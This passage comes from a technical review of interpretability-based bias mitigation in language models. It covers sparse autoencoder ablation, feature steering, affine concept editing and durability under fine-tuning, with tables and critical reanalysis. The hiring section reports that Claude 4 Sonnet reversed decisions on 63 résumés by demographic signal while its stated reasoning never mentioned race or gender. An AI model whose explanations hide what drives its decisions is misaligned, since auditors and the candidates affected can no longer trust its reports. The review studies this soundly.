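| Biased training data, no edit | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
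| Neurons ablated instead of features | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Gendered words deleted | 93.7% | 89.2% | not given |
| Balanced training data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

Retraining helped here, whereas refitting the profession classifier after LEACE undid most of the improvement. Gender perfectly predicted the label in the retraining data, so the improvement here is good evidence that the ablation had removed most of the gender signal this classifier could use.

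However, deleting words worked just as well. The post also showed that switching off only 10 of the 55 features, all at the embedding layer, brought accuracy to 85.6%, so most of the benefit came from features tied to particular words. The post concludes that the task is too easy to test SHIFT properly, not that the method fails. Deleting words is a sensible first step for a classifier that relies on pronouns, but it cannot help with a stereotype attached to a word the task needs, such as "nurse".

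### Choosing features in Gemma-2-9B

Shan and Mueller tested feature ablation on stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B, using a public set of sparse autoencoders for that model. Their prompts list eight words and ask the model to write a label after each. Two tasks measure demographic recognition, with first names from a set of 400 as the words and races or genders as the labels. The unedited model matched the data set's race label for 94.9% of names and its gender label for 87.3%. The other three tasks use 41 professions, and the labels are races, genders or levels of education.

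The researchers compared two scores for choosing features. Attribution uses integrated gradients to estimate how much a feature raises the probability of the model's answer. Correlation measures how closely a feature's activity tracks a demographic label, whether or not the model uses the feature. For each score, they set the top 100 features per layer to zero at the last token before the answer. They also tried zeroing only the features that ranked in the top 100 on both scores.

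They measured bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's distribution of labels P with a reference distribution R:

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

The sum runs over the labels c, and a value of zero means that the distributions are identical. The reference was an even split for gender and race, and US labour statistics for education. If a model labels a profession male 90% of the time, its KL divergence from an even split is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. At 70% it is about 0.08, a fall of more than three quarters, although the distance from an even split has only halved. A 6% fall in KL would move a 90/10 split only to about 89/11.

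| Features ablated | Bias measured | KL before | KL after | Change | Name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of names, attribution | Gender | 0.686 | 0.644 | −6.1% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Race of names, attribution | Race | 0.910 | 0.599 | −34.2% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| Race of names, correlation | Race | 0.910 | 1.125 | +23.6% | 94.9% → 95.2% |
| Race of names, intersection | Race | 0.910 | 1.784 | +96.0% | 94.9% → 95.1% |
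| Education, attribution | Education | 1.692 | 2.969 | +75.5% | not measured |
| Education, correlation | Education | 1.692 | 1.172 | −30.7% | not measured |

The best result for race was an average cut in bias of about a third, with a relative loss of 2.1% in name recognition. Bias fell sharply for sheriffs and engineers but rose for janitors and carpenters. Choosing features that appeared on both lists nearly doubled race bias.

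The 6.1% reduction in gender bias is based on very little data. Each profession appeared eight times, so its gender split depends on at most eight answers. Nearly all professions kept exactly the same split after the ablation. KL divergence fell by 0.59 for cook, 0.54 for CEO and 0.54 for supervisor, which accounts for almost the whole change in the average. With base-2 logarithms, KL falls by 0.54 when one of eight identical answers switches gender, so the reduction may amount to about three changed answers out of 328.

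For education, ablating the features selected by attribution made the model's answers much worse. The model fell back on its most common answer, a bachelor's degree, whatever the profession, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. It had assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time, and afterwards it always chose a bachelor's. The ablated features apparently carried information about what each job requires. Ablating features selected by correlation instead changed the answers for teachers to 50% master's, 38% bachelor's and 12% high school. This method lowered KL on average across professions, even though few teachers have only a high school education.

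Edits aimed at one attribute also changed others. Ablating the features chosen by attribution on the gender–profession task reduced gender bias by only 3.5% but raised the divergence for education by 34%. It also raised the perplexity of the model's answers, as measured by GPT-2 Large, by 70.5%, a sign of irregular formatting. The race edit in the second row of the table raised perplexity by only 3.4%.

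It is also unclear what the ablated features do. The ones with the highest attribution respond to dates, numbers, code and technical prose. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a proxy for competence, and competence as a proxy for race or gender. But the prompts are bare lists of words, so these features might instead help the model produce a formatted list. Someone choosing features by their descriptions, as in SHIFT, would probably not have selected these.

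Tests in other settings gave mixed results. On 240 Winogender sentences in which the pronoun goes against the occupation's stereotype, ablating the gender–profession features chosen by attribution raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. Ablating the intersected features raised it almost as much, to 78.3%, even though this had slightly increased gender bias on the profession task. Every race ablation increased race bias when the prompt asked for the label before each word instead of after it, so an edit chosen with one prompt format can have the opposite effect in another.

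The method also depends on having a suitable SAE. Shan and Mueller could not repeat the ablations on Llama models, because features in the available SAEs had attribution scores at or near zero.

### Steering features up or down

Ablation does nothing on inputs where a feature is already inactive. Steering adds a fixed amount of the feature's direction whether or not the feature is active, so it can strengthen a feature as well as weaken it. The best-known test on social bias is Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which used Claude 3 Sonnet, now several generations old. Researchers steered 29 features related to bias or politics and measured the effects on BBQ and general-knowledge tests. Steering factors between −5 and 5 left general knowledge largely intact, but stronger steering damaged it.

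Within that range, the effects did not always match the features' labels. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The labels were based on the texts that activate each feature, which don't necessarily show how the feature affects the output. Raising a "multiple perspectives" feature from 0 to 5 was more useful, reducing age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, although the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. In preliminary tests on abortion and immigration questions, changing the prompt was about as effective and as specific as steering.

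Some side effects of steering may be predictable. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how consistently steering 300 features in each of four models changed the output, and how much it disturbed other features. Statistics computed before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, helped identify features with cleaner effects. But the most informative statistic differed between models, and the study did not test social bias.

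### When an SAE is worth the trouble

Lamsiyah and colleagues (October 2026) found that how useful SAEs are depends on the task and the method they are compared with. In one benchmark they review, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same approach using SAE features. The two methods edited different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap.

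The survey recommends trying direct methods first when the target is already known. For gender or race, where labelled examples are easy to collect, that means comparing an SAE edit with an erasure method such as LEACE and with a change to the prompt. Shan and Mueller compared only different ways of choosing SAE features. The case for using an SAE is stronger when a model's bias depends on something nobody has thought to label, because a person can find it by looking through the influential features.

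## Testing whether a fix works in realistic use and lasts

An edit can lower a bias score on one benchmark and still reduce bias less than a one-line instruction in the prompt, fail when the prompt changes, or damage abilities that nobody measured. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, offers a checklist for interpretability research, under which a method should outperform standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings, and leave unrelated capabilities intact. The checklist also includes testing on large models and realistic data. It does not cover whether an edit survives further training, which anyone deploying an edited model also needs to know.

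### Beating an anti-bias prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested prompts and an internal edit on hiring decisions. They gave models real résumés of IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. The outcome gap here is the difference in interview rates between groups.

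Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on fair hiring. With otherwise simple prompts, the racial gap stayed below 2 percentage points in all four open models tested. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the anti-bias instructions, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. In Mistral Small 24B, adding details about Meta raised the racial gap from 2 points to 11.

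Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's details. Asking a model to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective.

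In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reached opposite decisions on 63 résumés depending on the demographic signal, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Because the model's explanations can look neutral even when its decisions are biased, an auditor has to compare its decisions on paired résumés.

Karvonen and Marks then applied affine concept editing to the open models. They ran each model on a separate set of synthetic decision prompts and averaged its activations for each group, giving r₊ and r₋ at every layer. They divided the difference by σ, the standard deviation of each coordinate, so that coordinates with a lot of other variation count for less. Rescaling the result to length 1 gives a direction u:

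u = [(r₊ − r₋) / σ], rescaled to length 1

The projection v·u measures how far an activation v lies along this direction. The target value b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections, and the edit moves every activation to it:

b = (r₊·u + r₋·u) / 2

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The edit does this for race and gender together, at every layer and every token.

Suppose the group averages are (3.5, 2) and (0.5, 0), and σ is (1, 0.5). Dividing their difference, (3, 2), by σ gives (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The average projections are 3.7 and 0.3, and b is 2. An activation of (5, 2.5) has a projection of 5, which is 3 above b. Subtracting 3u gives (3.2, 0.1), whose projection is 2.

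Ordinary ablation would set the projection to 0, which in this example is below both groups' averages. In preliminary tests, zeroing the demographic directions left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint is a less disruptive target because it lies between values the model normally produces.

Affine concept editing does not guarantee linear guardedness. In the example, the group averages become (2.48, 0.64) and (1.52, 1.36), so a linear classifier could still separate the groups. This is because dividing by σ turns u away from the line between the two averages, whereas LEACE moves activations along that line. The case for affine editing therefore depends on its effect on decisions, which was large. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

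Prompts do better in some other comparisons. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on BBQ's age questions with Qwen2.5-7B. Before any intervention, the model chose the stereotyped option in 51.5% of the questions it answered. A one-line prompt lowered this to 46.1%, while projecting out a steering direction raised it to 55.2%. However, Lin and colleagues found that only one prompting method reduced bias in every StereoSet category on Llama 3.2, and the reduction was marginal.

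Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, counted how often four methods lowered a model's preference for stereotypes on StereoSet. Prompting succeeded in 45% of runs, projecting out a bias direction at one layer in 35%, and projecting it out at five layers in 42.5%. BiasEdit, which trains small networks to change the model's weights, succeeded in 72.5%, but it was also trained on StereoSet examples. Internal edits don't reliably outperform prompts, so each edit needs to be compared with prompting separately.

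### Holding up in new contexts

Karvonen and Marks computed their directions from synthetic prompts and tested them on real résumés, so their main result already involves some transfer. They also anonymised the résumés and signalled race through membership of a college alumni network instead. The college was either Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, a bias that employers would miss if they only deleted names from résumés. The edit again shrank the gap to a low level.

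A college can also signal prestige or region. But using a race direction computed from separate data removed most of the gap, which suggests the models were responding at least partly to race.

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) found much weaker transfer. Nguyen and Tan asked Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to make admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. For each set of qualifications, they coded the four decisions as 0 or 1 and took the standard deviation. Their bias score is the average of these standard deviations times 100, so it runs from 0, when race never changes a decision, to 50.

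Prompts also failed to fix the bias here. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its admissions bias score from 13.54 to 19.60, where 0 is perfect. Another prompt brought the score to 0, but only because Gemma rejected every applicant, which made it useless for admissions.

Nguyen and Tan trained a "race subspace" so that swapping two applicants' activations within it would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. Their edit then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with an average over all races. This reduced Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions (from 13.54 to 5.75) and by 38% in hiring (from 8.55 to 5.31). In Llama, it reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

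The researchers next applied a subspace learned from admissions elsewhere. In hiring, removing it lowered Gemma's bias score from 7.28 to 2.67, but removing a random subspace also lowered the score, to 3.95. When they presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.

Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks had more success. They used one direction for each attribute, averaged over varied prompts and all tokens, and applied it at every layer. Nguyen and Tan trained a 500-dimensional subspace on one prompt format and applied it at one layer, to the last token only. A large trained subspace may capture details of the prompt format that an average over varied prompts would cancel out. Karvonen and Marks also used larger models, with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Neither study varied these factors one at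 a time, so the cause is unclear.

The hiring study covers only Black and white, male and female candidates, and the edited models are open ones from 2024 and 2025. It does not reproduce a full hiring pipeline, and most of its prompts lack a detailed job description.

### Leaving other behaviour alone

Karvonen and Marks checked for side effects by running MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and tracking the overall share of candidates accepted.

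| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change in points | Acceptance rate, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | −0.10 | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | −0.48 | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | −1.11 | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | −3.71 | 53.5% → 67.0% |

*Fairness Mediator* (2025) reports average MMLU losses of 0.11% for INLP and 0.15% for DAMA across four models, so the loss in Gemma-3 12B is large by comparison.

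Correcting bias can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, though Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to it. If two equally large groups have rates 12 points apart and both end up between their old rates, the average moves by at most 6 points. The edit must also have made this model more likely to accept candidates in general. An employer using it would need to check the threshold for an interview as well as the gap between groups.

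A bias score can also improve because a model stops answering. Li and colleagues show that BBQ's score for questions whose context leaves the answer open is a product of two factors:

score = (share answered) × (2 × stereotyped share of those answers − 1)

A question counts as answered if the model chose something other than "unknown". On religion questions, steering Qwen2.5-7B lowered the score only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072. But the share answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%, so the score's second factor, bias among the answered questions, must have risen from about 0.09 to 0.15.

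When the context settles the answer, "unknown" is an error. In a test of 1,500 such questions, steering changed 20.8% of the answers to "unknown". This problem varies by model. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering barely changed the share of questions answered, and it lowered the stereotype score in all six categories tested when the context settled the answer. Reporting the share of questions answered alongside the bias score would show whether steering lowered bias without making the model answer fewer questions.

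StereoSet has no "unknown" option, but its meaningless option can reveal similar damage. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), an edit to Mistral-7B's representations reduced stereotyped choices from 60.8% to 42.5% and raised meaningless ones from 7.8% to 21.0%. Most of the stereotyped choices that disappeared were therefore replaced by meaningless answers rather than anti-stereotyped ones.

Chand and colleagues looked for effects on other biases. They applied their four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, aiming each time at gender, race, religion or profession, and then measured all four. Their main measure combines bias with coherence:

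combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, and S is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype. Only 20.6% of the 160 experiments significantly improved the score for the targeted category, while scores for untargeted categories got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. On average, methods aimed at race lowered the score by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession.

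A loss of coherence also lowers the score, so some of the 31.5% of cases may reflect that rather than a spread of bias. The religion category has only 78 items, so its results are noisy. Still, the results match Shan and Mueller's findings with SAE features and Anthropic's with feature steering. In both, edits aimed at one attribute changed bias on another.

Fine-tuning may make steering less precise. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, ICML 2025 workshop) compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, and the difference did not show in aggregate scores. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap. Most deployed models are fine-tuned, so testing only the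 pretrained version is not enough.

### When a model needs to recognise race

An edit that weakens a model's ability to recognize race could increase bias if the model relies on that ability to detect stereotypes. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment training, the fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful and harmless, has had this effect.

One study compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. It used explicit prompts to test whether the model agreed with a stereotype, and alignment reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. It used implicit prompts to have the model pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. Llama did so 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% after. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and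 "white", the aligned model's rate was 38.5%.

The researchers suspected that the aligned model was reading "black" and "white" as colours, and that its training against racial bias therefore did not take effect. To test this, they took the activations for these words from implicit prompts in the smaller Llama 3 8B and inserted them into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The activations favoured "color" in the aligned model and neither answer strongly in the unaligned model.

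Finally, they made the aligned 8B model more likely to represent "black" and "white" as racial terms. Replacing its activations for the two words with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%, and worked best in early layers. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms cut it to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only the early layers worked equally well and also reduced biased answers on BBQ's race questions from 46.5% to 26.4%. It raised the share of responses that gave no clear answer from 0.7% to 3.7%, whereas fine-tuning that included later layers raised it to about 17%.

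This is good evidence that recognising race can reduce bias in an aligned model. It is weaker evidence against erasure, because Sun and colleagues added racial information and did not test the effect of removing it. They also tested only Llama 3 models, and the effect depends on the double meaning of "black" and "white".

One reply is that an edit can change how a model makes a decision without removing its ability to recognise race or gender. Karvonen and Marks say they aim to stop race and gender from influencing interview decisions, not to erase every demographic concept. Their results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues if recognising race causes the gap in hiring decisions but leads the model to correct for bias in word-association tasks.

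However, their edit changes every token at every layer, and they did not measure whether the model could still recognize demographics afterwards. An edit at the last token, like Nguyen and Tan's, fits the reply better because it leaves the activations at the applicant's name unchanged. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) also targets the path from an attribute to a prediction, but in a model for tabular data. A developer relying on this reply should test recognition and decisions separately on the edited model.

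### Surviving further training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after someone has removed a bias from it. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) used causal mediation analysis to study this in GPT-2. They first trained models to reduce gender bias, either by swapping gendered words in the training text or by increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They then fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and measured the total effect of replacing a profession with "man" or "woman".

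| Model | Total effect before fine-tuning | Total effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 2.865 | 0.122 |
| Gendered words swapped | 2.046 | 0.116 |
| Increased dropout | 1.858 | 0.092 |

Jeoung and Diesner conclude that the debiasing was robust to fine-tuning. But the total effect ended up almost as low in the model without debiasing, so fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the change. A total effect near zero could also mean that the model no longer used even "man" and "woman" to choose a pronoun, and so had lost factual gender information. A second bias measure, based on associations between sentences, did not confirm the improvement. The study did not test edits to particular components.

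*GRADIEND* (2025) tested a method that reduces bias by editing a model's weights, applying it either before or after fine-tuning on a task that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 lost the improvement when it was fine-tuned after the edit. In most of the other models, fine-tuning alone reduced bias, so the order mattered less. Editing last prevents fine-tuning from overwriting the edit, and it left task performance unaffected in seven of ten cases. Editing first takes less work for a developer who wants to reuse one model for several tasks, but each fine-tuned version then needs its own bias test.

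Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that the effect of steering built into a model's weights can fade with further training, so it needs rechecking. The paper did not test social bias.

Affine concept editing changes activations while the model runs, so fine-tuning cannot overwrite it. But fine-tuning can still change the activations that the edit works on, so directions computed on the old model may no longer be accurate. Karvonen and Marks did not test this. After any further training, the safest course is to recompute the directions and repeat the comparison on paired résumés.
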